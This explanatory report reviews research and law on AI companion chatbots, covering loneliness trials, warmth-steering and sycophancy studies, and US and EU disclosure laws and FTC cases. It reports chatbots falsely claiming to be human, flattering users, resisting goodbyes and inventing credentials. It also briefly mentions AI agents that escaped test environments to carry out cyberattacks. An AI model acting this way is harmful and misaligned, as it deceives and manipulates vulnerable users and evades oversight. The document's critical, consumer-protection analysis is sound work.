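The largest trial, with 12,365 participants according to Osmonbekov, found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The people assigned to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and saw less of friends and family, although they rated the chats as pleasant.

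These effects may be small. The team's registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), was to recruit enough people to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary.) The researchers never saw the conversations, so they relied on participants to report how often they chatted. Because the control group had no daily task, the trial can't separate the effects of talking to an AI from those of thinking about one's problems every day. Fréget suggests that the chats may have prolonged rumination, which keeping a diary might also do.

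In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also interacted with more people face to face, but their mood did not measurably change.

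The effect on loneliness was largest among people who had held an account the longest, while daily hours of use made no difference. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion, and 84.4% used it most often for work and other practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues their questions instead. A chatbot can therefore reduce human contact without having a persona, flattering users or claiming to be lonely, so the loneliness in the French trial should not all be attributed to companionship.

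### What happens when the character is warmer

The groups in both of these trials differed in how much they used AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) instead varied how the AI behaved. The researchers modified a Meta language model with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector made the model joke, express emotions, confide in the user and claim experiences it had never had. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

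The team assigned 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population, to one of five settings between these extremes. These participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and some about politics. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the warm settings 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. The sadness people felt when conversations ended averaged 6 points higher with the warm settings, and it increased over the month. People who had used those settings were also nearly 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. But the warm and cold groups did not differ measurably in emotional health, loneliness or social connection at the end.

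Attachment was strongest at the moderately warm setting, 0.5 on a scale where 1 was the warmest. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse afterwards at the coldest setting, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more as they liked it less, a pattern they regard as a possible sign of dependence. Overall, 23% of participants fitted it. The team expresses the effect of the warm settings as a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one:

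1 / 23 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

If the two rates lay on either side of the overall 23%, they would be roughly 25 in 100 people with a warm model and 21 in 100 with a cold one. Among people who talked about personal matters with a warm model, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold model.

A person fits this pattern if their sadness at parting rises over the month while their liking falls. That can happen to someone who leads a normal life, so the pattern falls well short of addiction. Most of the 21 in 100 would have fitted it whichever model they had. But the result shows that the manner a company chooses for its model can change how attached people become without measurably improving their wellbeing. It also gives companies a reason to distrust ratings from a first conversation, when warmth looks most appealing.

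Flattery may affect users' other relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week trial in which people sought personal advice every other day from either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI made dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding. This is a change in attitudes, and people may still keep seeing friends they find tiring.

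### Heavy use and real partners

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran that year. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to different types of conversation. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that the heaviest users were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence than other participants.

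Reports of this trial can easily mislead, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to heavy use. Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day and could choose to chat longer, and lonely people may have been more likely to do so. De Freitas also points out that the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the average participant would have been better off doing something else.

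Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots for company, and that use may also make them lonelier. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later on, and people who did so tended to become lonelier. This is better evidence than a single survey, but something else, such as a divorce, could still have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

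*Love, Actually?* (2026), by Jiang and colleagues, is a randomised experiment on romance with AI. Chen and Hiniker summarise its finding as a drain on time and energy for human relationships, but only "for some populations", so it doesn't support a general claim that AI partners ruin real relationships. Surveys can't support that claim either. In the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, but some may have started because the relationship was already failing.

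### Why the trials disagree

Suppose that Lena's loneliness is 50 out of 100 before she talks to her companion and 43 afterwards. By the next evening it is back at 50. Over a month, the chats replace a weekly dinner with her sister, and her usual level creeps up to 52. A researcher who measures her before and after each chat finds a benefit of 7 points, and one who compares the start and end of the month finds a harm of 2. Both are right. (The figures are invented, but De Freitas and colleagues found relief of this immediate kind, while Fréget and colleagues measured people four weeks apart.)

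The choice of comparison matters as much, since a companion compares well with YouTube but poorly with a fellow student. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, every group talked to an AI, so comparing the groups would not reveal any harm that all the versions caused equally. Their results slightly resemble those of the French trial, because people who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had chatted only once, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm.

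The volunteers also differ from a companion app's customers. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. The French participants chatted because researchers asked them to, while a companion app's customers come looking for company and might benefit more from the chats or be harmed more by them. Someone in a two-year relationship with a companion is hard to study in any of these ways, because researchers can't randomly assign people to two years of attachment.

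Only a trial that varies the design can show that the design does the harm.

| Trial | What differed between the groups | Does it test a design? |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | A companion or no companion | No |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one day | Companion, person, video or nothing; in one group, the AI passed as human | Only false humanness, and only its immediate effect |
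| UBC Psychology | A student, a chatbot or a journal | No |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal chats or usual habits | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | No |
| OpenAI and MIT | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Partly: the voice styles |
| Kirk and colleagues | Five degrees of warmth and human-like behaviour | Yes |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Sycophantic or neutral advice | Yes |

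Even the trial by Kirk and colleagues tested several traits together. Its warm settings combined humour and interest in the user, which most people would call good company, with invented emotions and experiences, which are a form of false humanness. If the invented experiences caused the attachment, a company could remove them and keep the humour, but if the humour caused it, there may be little to object to. No group in the trial met a character that pleaded, threatened or sold anything, so the trial provides no evidence about the worst practices in commercial apps.

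### People who call themselves addicted

Shen and colleagues studied 334 Reddit posts and comments by people describing addictive chatbot use, and sorted the accounts into three types. In "escapist roleplay", the user is absorbed in a story. In "pseudosocial companion" addiction, the user is attached to a character as a friend or partner. In an "epistemic rabbit hole", the user can't stop asking questions, which doesn't require a companion character. The researchers argue that in all three types, users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

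The posts describe symptoms known from research on other addictions, such as conflict with the rest of life and relapse after trying to stop. Distinguishing between types may help people who want to quit. For example, replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed more promising for those addicted to role-play.

But the study can't show how common addiction is. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so nearly everyone they found already believed they had a problem. To estimate how common it is, researchers would need to sample from all users, including contented ones, and test whether use had damaged their work, sleep or relationships. Some critics doubt that "addiction" is the right word, because there is so little evidence of such damage.

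### Six kinds of harm

| Harm | Best evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Audits of shops and subscriptions; the book experiment | Strong that apps press people to pay; weak on how much users lose |
| Time | The goodbye experiments; self-described addicts | Strong for delays of a minute or so; weak for lost hours |
| Distress | Kirk and colleagues; reactions to app updates | Good for mild sadness; limited to cases and surveys for severe distress |
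| Lost human contact | Fréget and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues | Fairly good for AI use in general; weak for manipulative design |
| Loss of privacy | Privacy policies; the sale of Character.AI | Strong that companies hold intimate data; little evidence yet of injury from it |
| Physical danger | Deaths, including Wongbandue's, and lawsuits | Strong that some users have died after such chats; cause disputed and rate unknown |

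Companies can distress users by taking a companion away as well as by making it clingy. De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts that found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health after Replika removed erotic role-play. When Replika users imagined losing their companion, they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet. A regulator that forces an abrupt change on a companion app could therefore hurt some of the people it means to protect.

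Privacy harms differ from the others because a user may not notice them for years. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated their comfort with sharing personal information at an average of 68 out of 100, and the warm settings raised it by another 2.5 points. So users confide even in a fairly cold chatbot, and most of the risk depends on what the company later does with the information.

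Trials are least useful for measuring physical danger, because researchers rightly exclude or monitor people at risk, and deaths are too rare to appear in samples of this size. If none of 1,000 users came to serious harm in a trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Among the roughly ten million American adults who use chatbots for companionship, that rate would mean about 30,000 people seriously harmed.

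## Laws that make a character say it is a machine, and whether notices work

The trials have not established how much harm companion characters do or which features cause it. Lawmakers in several US states and the European Union have acted anyway, usually by first requiring a notice that the character is an AI. A notice costs a company little, doesn't change the character for people who enjoy it, and is easy for an official to check. But it only helps users who would otherwise believe something false, and only if the character doesn't contradict it later.

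### New York: a notice for everyone

New York's companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. To qualify, a system must remember earlier sessions and preferences, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a conversation about personal matters. The law exempts customer service bots and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that the second exemption covers ChatGPT, even when a user has it act as a boyfriend.

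The operator (whoever runs or provides the companion) must clearly tell users they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Adults and children get the same notice. The law also requires companions to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services.

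Users cannot sue under this law. The state's attorney general can ask a court to stop a breach and impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, which goes into a suicide prevention fund.

New York's rule requires a reminder only after three hours of continuous chat. Someone who talks to a character for 40 minutes every evening would see about 30 opening notices a month but no reminders, even though that adds up to about 20 hours of conversation.

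### California: a notice for those who might be fooled

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers more products. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it doesn't depend on whether the company built them for companionship. The law exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice assistants.

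California's law requires less notice for adults than New York's. An operator must notify them only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, and the law doesn't set a time for this notice or require the operator to repeat it. An earlier version of the bill required reminders every three hours for all users. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments limited the reminders to users the operator knows to be minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, which led some supporters to withdraw their support.

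A company can therefore argue that it owes adults no notice because its app so obviously sells AI companions that no reasonable person could be fooled. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) says the statute doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway.

An operator must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind them to take a break and tell them again that the chatbot is not human.

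Unlike New York, California lets users sue. Someone who suffers an actual injury from a breach can recover their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. These claims could exceed New York's penalties. A year-long breach in New York could cost a company up to about $5.5 million, while 10,000 injured Californians with one violation each could claim at least $10 million. Proving the injuries would be hard, because a court may not recognise brief embarrassment as one.

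SB 243 also gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. A second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, addresses this. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. Operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, and Eichen and Leong expect that asking users to state their age will not be enough. The new protections replace SB 243's rules for minors and include turning off lasting memory by default. Turning off memory could change a companion far more than a notice does, because a character that forgets earlier conversations is much less like a friend.

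### Other state laws

Twelve states had companion laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Only those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force as of December 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Parts of Connecticut's SB 5 took effect in October 2026, but its companion rules start on 1 January 2027.

| State | In force | Notice to adults | Notice to minors | Who can sue |
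|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | At the start, then every three hours | The same | Attorney general |
| California | January 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled | Always, with a reminder every three hours | Injured users |
| Hawaii | July 2026 | If a reasonable person would be misled | Always on screen, or at the start and hourly | The state, not users |
| Connecticut | January 2027 | If a reasonable person would be misled: always on screen, or at the start and every three hours | The same, but hourly instead of every three hours | Attorney general; users only over the rules for minors |

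Most of the remaining states use similar schedules. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island as requiring reminders every three hours for all users, as New York does. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors. Washington requires reminders at the same intervals as Connecticut.

Maine's rule isn't limited to companions. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) forbid using a chatbot in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice.

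These rules all concern what the company displays, but some newer laws also cover what the character writes. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from producing anything that "refutes or conflicts with" a notice. This part of the act isn't limited to minors, although Tobey and colleagues single out Washington for protecting users of every age from claims to be human. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that Connecticut allows private suits only over minors' use of companions.

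Hawaii's much narrower *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (Hawaii Legislature, 2026) requires reasonable measures to prevent a companion from passing as human while a user is seeking or receiving help over suicide or self-harm. On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars chatbots that pretend to be human to minors, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). Possible penalties include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

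### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a system meant to interact with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first use. The provider is the company that offers the system under its own name, so on a platform like Character.AI the duty would fall on the company even if a user had written the character.

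The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in an amending law published on 24 July, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the delay to Article 50 covers only the marking of AI-generated text, images, sound and video, for systems already on the market, so chatbot providers got no extra time for their notices.

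A provider owes no notice if it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with AI. Companion companies have little scope to use this exception under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. In the Commission's view, the exception applies only where "almost no doubt" remains about what the user is talking to. A company cannot rely on it if the system is open to the general public, including children, elderly people or others to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with AI.

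This approach suits a case like Wongbandue's better than the American one does, because the Commission considers who is likely to use a product, while the FTC considers whom the company targets. The users of something as popular as Messenger are likely to include confused elderly people.

Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary for AI companions because users may become attached to them. The system must disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems likely to be confused about it. A general statement that a website uses AI is not enough, which would be a problem for an inbox like Linky's that mixes messages from people and characters. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read Article 50 less strictly.

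### "I'm real" under each law

Suppose Joan, who is 67, has been chatting for 40 minutes with a character called Marco. A small banner above the chat reads "AI". She asks for an honest answer about whether anybody is there. The character replies, "I'm real, Joan. I'm right here." The next morning, she buys a $60 train ticket to visit him.

The banner may not be enough in New York, where the law requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The banner's two letters could just as easily describe a feature of the app. If the company had shown Joan the required notice as a full sentence when she opened the chat, it would have complied with the notice rule despite Marco's answer. The next reminder would not be due for another two hours and twenty minutes.

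In California, Joan could argue that the company owed her a notice because Marco's reply could mislead a reasonable person. The company would answer that the banner was the notice, and a court would have to decide whether "AI" in small type was clear and conspicuous. If Joan won, she could point to the ticket as her injury and recover $1,000, because that is more than she lost. Hawaii's law applies nearly the same test, but she could not sue under it.

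Starting in January, Connecticut's rules would cover the reply itself. The company might argue that "I'm real" is not a claim to be human, since software is real too. That argument is weak given what Joan asked, and the reply also conflicts with the banner. But Connecticut requires only reasonable measures, so one false answer would not prove a breach. The attorney general would need to know what the company had done to prevent such answers and how often they occurred.

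The European Commission's reading of Article 50 is the most favourable to Joan. Under that reading, the system should have been built to tell her what Marco was when she asked, regardless of the banner's wording. General consumer law may also apply to the false answer.

### What users do when they already know

The usual objection to notices is that most users don't need them. Few of the committed users in earlier studies seemed to think their companions were human, and participants in the goodbye experiments knew Jessie was software but were still polite to her. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people attached emotional significance to conversations they knew were artificial. If Joan already knows what Marco is and stays because she believes he gets lonely, she learns nothing new from the banner.

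There are few good experiments on how these notices affect people. The closest is De Freitas's one-day trial, in which people felt less lonely after chatting with an AI companion whether or not they knew it was an AI. The trial measured relief from loneliness rather than attachment, but it suggests that people can get much of the comfort without believing the companion is human. A notice might therefore remove little of the benefit, but for the same reason it might do little to weaken an unhealthy attachment.

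Knowing that an adviser is a machine doesn't make people ignore its advice, either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a single twenty-minute conversation, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. These figures don't measure the effect of a label, which would require a comparison with people who thought the same advice came from a human.

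A notice could also tell users more. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of active Character.AI users, found lower well-being among people who confided more in companionship chats, although unhappy people may have more to confide. It recommends telling users explicitly that a chatbot is not a person, has no feelings or experience, and cannot replace human care. The notices that New York, California and Hawaii require for adults cover only the first point. A notice that the chatbot has no feelings would at least address Joan's worry that Marco gets lonely, but the character would probably undermine the notice the next time it told her it had missed her.

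### AI Watchdog: a warning at the right moment

A warning can instead respond to what the chatbot has just written. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a browser tool with an animated dog that stays on the screen during a conversation. A separate language model checks each of the chatbot's replies for flattery, brand bias, harmful advice, claims to have human feelings or experiences, and changes the user did not ask for. The dog can alert the user when the model finds any of these.

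The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a partly manipulative chatbot. The team assigned them to five groups of about 30. One group had no help, two learned about manipulative patterns before they started, and two received warnings as the patterns appeared. One group in each pair was also asked to respond to the tool's prompts in writing, which was meant to make people think harder.

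Only simple warnings during the conversation clearly reduced how often people followed manipulative recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response, the rate was 63.0%, too close to both other figures to show whether the writing helped or hurt. Teaching people beforehand made no clear difference.

Surprisingly, the warnings that worked did not make people better at flagging manipulation. Participants flagged claims to human feelings or experiences most often, but still only 14% of the time, and they followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with those claims. Perhaps the dog made people more cautious even though they couldn't explain what was wrong.

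With about 30 people per group, the true benefit could be much larger or smaller than 18 points. Nobody in the experiment was attached to the chatbot, and someone in an intimate conversation might find the dog unbearable. The tool must also read everything the chatbot writes. The team chose a model that could eventually run on the user's own device, so that private chats would not have to go to another company.

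### Recognising manipulation and yielding anyway

Other research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues review also suggests that people who notice manipulation do not always resist it. In one experiment, people who correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. In five studies with 7,286 participants, training helped people recognise emotional manipulation but did not help them judge what was true unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy. "Sponsored" labels had a similarly weak effect on shoppers in the book experiment.

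One explanation is that a person can recognise a sales pitch and still want the book. They may also feel rude ignoring a character that has been kind to them. In the later summary of the goodbye research, however, people who noticed an intent to manipulate were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Recognition may therefore protect people better against some tactics than others.

### Who gains from a reminder, and who might lose

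There seems to be no published trial of the reminders every three hours that several states have chosen. Research on security warnings gives reasons to doubt that they work. People get used to a repeated warning and stop noticing it, though changing its appearance slows this down. The European Commission also warns of this problem, which it calls "banner blindness". People are also more likely to disregard a message that interrupts them than one that arrives at a quieter moment, and a reminder on a fixed timer will often interrupt someone in the middle of a sentence.

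Reminders could also hurt some isolated users. A widower who talks to his companion because nobody else is awake at three in the morning may already know that it is software. Telling him so every hour might only remind him that nobody is there. If he closed the app, he might feel worse and still have no one to call. This harm is plausible but has not yet been shown, and people got comfort from companions they knew were artificial, which gives some reason to think that an occasional reminder would not do much damage.

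The better case for notices is that they may help the minority of users who really do believe the character is human. For them, that false belief can be the whole danger, as it probably was for Wongbandue, so a notice can be justified even if many other users find it pointless. Someone with memory problems may forget a notice within a day, so New York's daily notice could help them more than a single one at sign-up.

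But a confused user has to see the notice and understand it, and the label under Billie's name evidently wasn't enough for Wongbandue. He was at least paying attention to the answer when he asked whether she was real, so a rule requiring an honest reply to a sincere question would probably have helped him more than an hourly banner. It would also spare the widower who never asks from repeated reminders.

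A company whose app has long-term users could test these remedies by randomly assigning people to an opening notice, regular reminders, or a character that always answers honestly when someone sincerely asks. The researchers would need to track isolated users separately, since an average could hide harm to them. They would also need to recruit people with memory problems, through clinics and with their families' help, because an ordinary sample might not include anyone who believed that a character was waiting to meet them in person.

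## Consumer law against the deception and the manipulation themselves

General consumer law can deal directly with a character that pleads with users not to leave, or an app that sells access to a person who doesn't exist, without a rule written for AI. A notice at the top of a chat doesn't address either practice. US regulators were already using consumer law a decade ago against dating sites that invented admirers for customers who had not yet paid.

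### Invented admirers

In October 2014, the FTC settled its first case against an online dating service. JDI Dating, a company based in England, ran 18 websites where people could set up a profile for free. New members immediately received messages from people who seemed to live nearby and want to meet them, but they could reply only if they bought a membership, which cost $10 to $30 a month. According to the FTC, nearly all these messages came from computer-generated profiles that JDI had created and called "Virtual Cupids". The only sign of this was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page, which users were unlikely to notice or understand.

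The agency charged JDI with misrepresenting who had sent the messages. It also objected to the billing, because subscriptions renewed automatically and JDI disclosed this only in its dense terms and conditions. According to an FTC blog post (2014), when customers tried to cancel, the company often asked why they wanted to leave, or agreed to cancel and kept charging them. The settlement required JDI to pay $616,165 in redress and to tell potential members clearly that they would hear from virtual profiles, but it did not ban the profiles.

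The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) concerns a similar practice at Ashley Madison, a site for married people looking for affairs. Its American members had created about five male profiles for every female one. Until August 2014, staff filled the gap with "engager profiles", using photographs and details from members who had been inactive for at least a year. In 2014 the site had 28,417 of these profiles, and all but three were female. The profiles sent winks and stock messages to members who had no credits and would have to pay to reply.

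That choice of recipients is good evidence of what the profiles were for. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that they led many members to upgrade but didn't estimate how many. The settlement also covered a huge data breach, so it is hard to tell how much of the penalty was for the false profiles. The FTC obtained a judgment of $8.75 million but suspended most of it once the operators had paid $828,500. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia shared another $828,500.

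### Match and the scammers' messages

The FTC had much better figures when it sued Match Group, the owner of Match.com, in September 2019. This time scammers, rather than the company, had created the accounts. Match.com's software sent emails advertising the scammers' messages to people who had not subscribed. One email included the lines "He just emailed you!" and "Could he be the one?" Recipients had to subscribe to read the message.

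According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019), Match found in its own analysis that people bought 499,691 subscriptions between June 2016 and May 2018 within 24 hours of an advertisement for a fraudulent message. The company also held back messages from suspicious accounts to subscribers until it had reviewed them, but delivered such messages to non-subscribers at once. About 2.25 million non-subscribers received messages that Match would have withheld from subscribers, and more than 250,000 of them, or about one in nine, subscribed within a day.

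Some of these people would have subscribed anyway, so the figures don't show how many sales the false admirers produced. A comparison with people who had received no message that week would have given a better estimate. Match said the agency had "relied on cherry-picked data", according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com*. The figures do show that Match was measuring how many subscriptions followed these advertisements, which weakens its claim that it was merely passing on other people's messages.

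In March 2022, before anyone tested the evidence, Judge Ed Kinkeade dismissed under Section 230 both of the FTC's claims against Match about the scammers' messages, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor. He also ruled out the refunds the agency wanted under four of its five claims. Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine For Defrauding Customers* reports that $844 million in losses was at stake. In August 2025, Match agreed to pay $14 million to settle the remaining claims, which the FTC lists as a misleading guarantee, the suspension of customers who disputed bills, and obstacles to cancelling. Bloomberg Law's *Match Group to Pay $14 Million to Resolve FTC Deception Suit* (2025) reports that the company admitted no liability.

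In 2021, the Supreme Court held in AMG Capital Management v. FTC that the provision behind many of the agency's court cases, including the one against Ashley Madison, allows orders to stop a practice but not refunds. If the FTC won a similar case against a companion company today, it might get an order to stop the deception but no money for users. It could still seek refunds if the company had also broken a more specific rule, such as the one on subscription renewals, or if the agency took the slower route through its own proceedings.

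### Who wrote the false person

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as its provider, so the protection depends on who created or developed it.

In an earlier dating case, a customer named Robert Anthony accused Yahoo of inventing profiles and sending them to subscribers whose memberships were about to end. Whyte (2006), in *Anthony v. Yahoo! Inc*, let the fraud claims go ahead because a company that makes a false profile is the provider of that profile. The judge also allowed a claim about real profiles of people who had left the service, because Anthony was objecting to the way Yahoo presented them as available. Whyte was ruling only on whether Anthony could sue, and so assumed the allegations were true without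 deciding whether they were.

Kinkeade distinguished Match from Yahoo because the FTC had not accused Match of creating the accounts. Match's software sent an advertisement whenever one user contacted another, whether or not the contact was genuine, and he treated the software as a neutral tool for passing on messages. Goldman, in *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*, calls this a "rare and surprisingly bad loss for the FTC". The ruling is hard to reconcile with the part of the Yahoo decision about former members, because Match itself wrote "Could he be the one?" to promote a scammer's message. Goldman also notes that in 2024 an Ohio appeals court refused Match Section 230 protection for its own marketing claims.

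On a companion platform, a user and the company often write different parts of the same character:

| What the user sees | Who wrote it | Likely protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor of psychiatry" in Emilie's description | Apparently another user | Strong |
| Emilie's false licence number | Probably the company's model | Weak |
| "I'm REAL" from Big sis Billie | Meta's model, playing Meta's own persona | Weakest |
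| A flirtatious message from a real Linky user | That user | Strong for the message, less certain for the way the app presents it |

Character.AI's best argument would be that its model only carries out a user's instructions, as a word processor prints whatever someone types. This argument is stronger when the user has written "always insist that you are human", because the model then contributes little beyond the wording. It is weaker when the user has written only "psychiatrist, kind, British", because the model itself then supplies the false credential that makes the reply unlawful. The words "in part" also allow a court to hold that both the user and the company provided the reply.

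Kentucky has made roughly this argument in its suit against Character.AI. If the court accepted the argument, that would only remove a defence, and the state would still have to prove that the characters deceived people.

### What the FTC is asking the companies

The FTC has so far studied companion characters but has not sued over them. In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The questions cover topics including how each company makes money from engagement, how it develops and approves characters, what it tells users about them, and how it tests for harm before and after release.

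These answers could show what companies knew, which is the largest gap in the public evidence. Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner, mentioned reports that employees had warned companion companies about releasing chatbots without doing enough to protect young users (Holyoak's statement on the study).

But the list of companies leaves out the makers of most specialist apps. It includes none of the companies behind the five apps in the Dublin audit. Of the six apps in the Harvard study of goodbyes, it covers only Character.AI, leaving out PolyBuzz and Talkie, whose characters resisted goodbyes most often. The inquiry also concentrates on children and teenagers. In February 2026, the leaders of the Senate's committee on ageing, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), wrote to the FTC about the risks of chatbots to older adults and people with disabilities, which would include people like Thongbue Wongbandue.

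The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that he expected to publish the report sometime in 2027. Such studies usually take about five years, and he said he had kept the list of companies short so that the findings would not be out of date. He plans to rely on the existing law of deception, unfairness and false advertising instead of new doctrines for AI. He also wants to understand the market before bringing cases.

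There are reasonable arguments for waiting. A case built on a misunderstanding of how characters work could fail and leave a bad precedent, as the Match case did. But companies change these products every few months, and users get no remedy while the agency studies them. Waiting also seems unnecessary for simple false claims, such as a character's claim to be human, because the agency doesn't need a market study to know they are untrue.

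The FTC has since begun a separate investigation. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed on 30 September that it was examining the risks these companies' technology poses to consumers. The article links the investigation to AI agents that escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks, so the investigation may have little to do with companionship.

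### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have already sued. Florida sued OpenAI and chief executive Sam Altman in June 2026, and Ferguson praised the suit even though he was not ready to bring a similar one. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

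Manipulative design is a supporting argument in these eight suits. The states cite some OpenAI models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. To prove that intent, they would need records of why OpenAI trained its models as it did, since training on users' approval can teach a model to flatter without anyone planning it.

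The charge about safety claims is easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI told parents with what its staff knew at the time. The court wouldn't need to decide whether the company wanted users to become dependent, only whether it knew they might and told them otherwise. This may be why the states put the safety claims first, although such a case could end with OpenAI changing its marketing and barely changing the model.

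### One goodbye under five rules

JDI's customers thought they were paying to meet a woman. Most people who pay for an AI companion know they are not paying to meet a real person, so the dating cases apply best where an app hides that a character is software, and much less well where a character pleads with the user.

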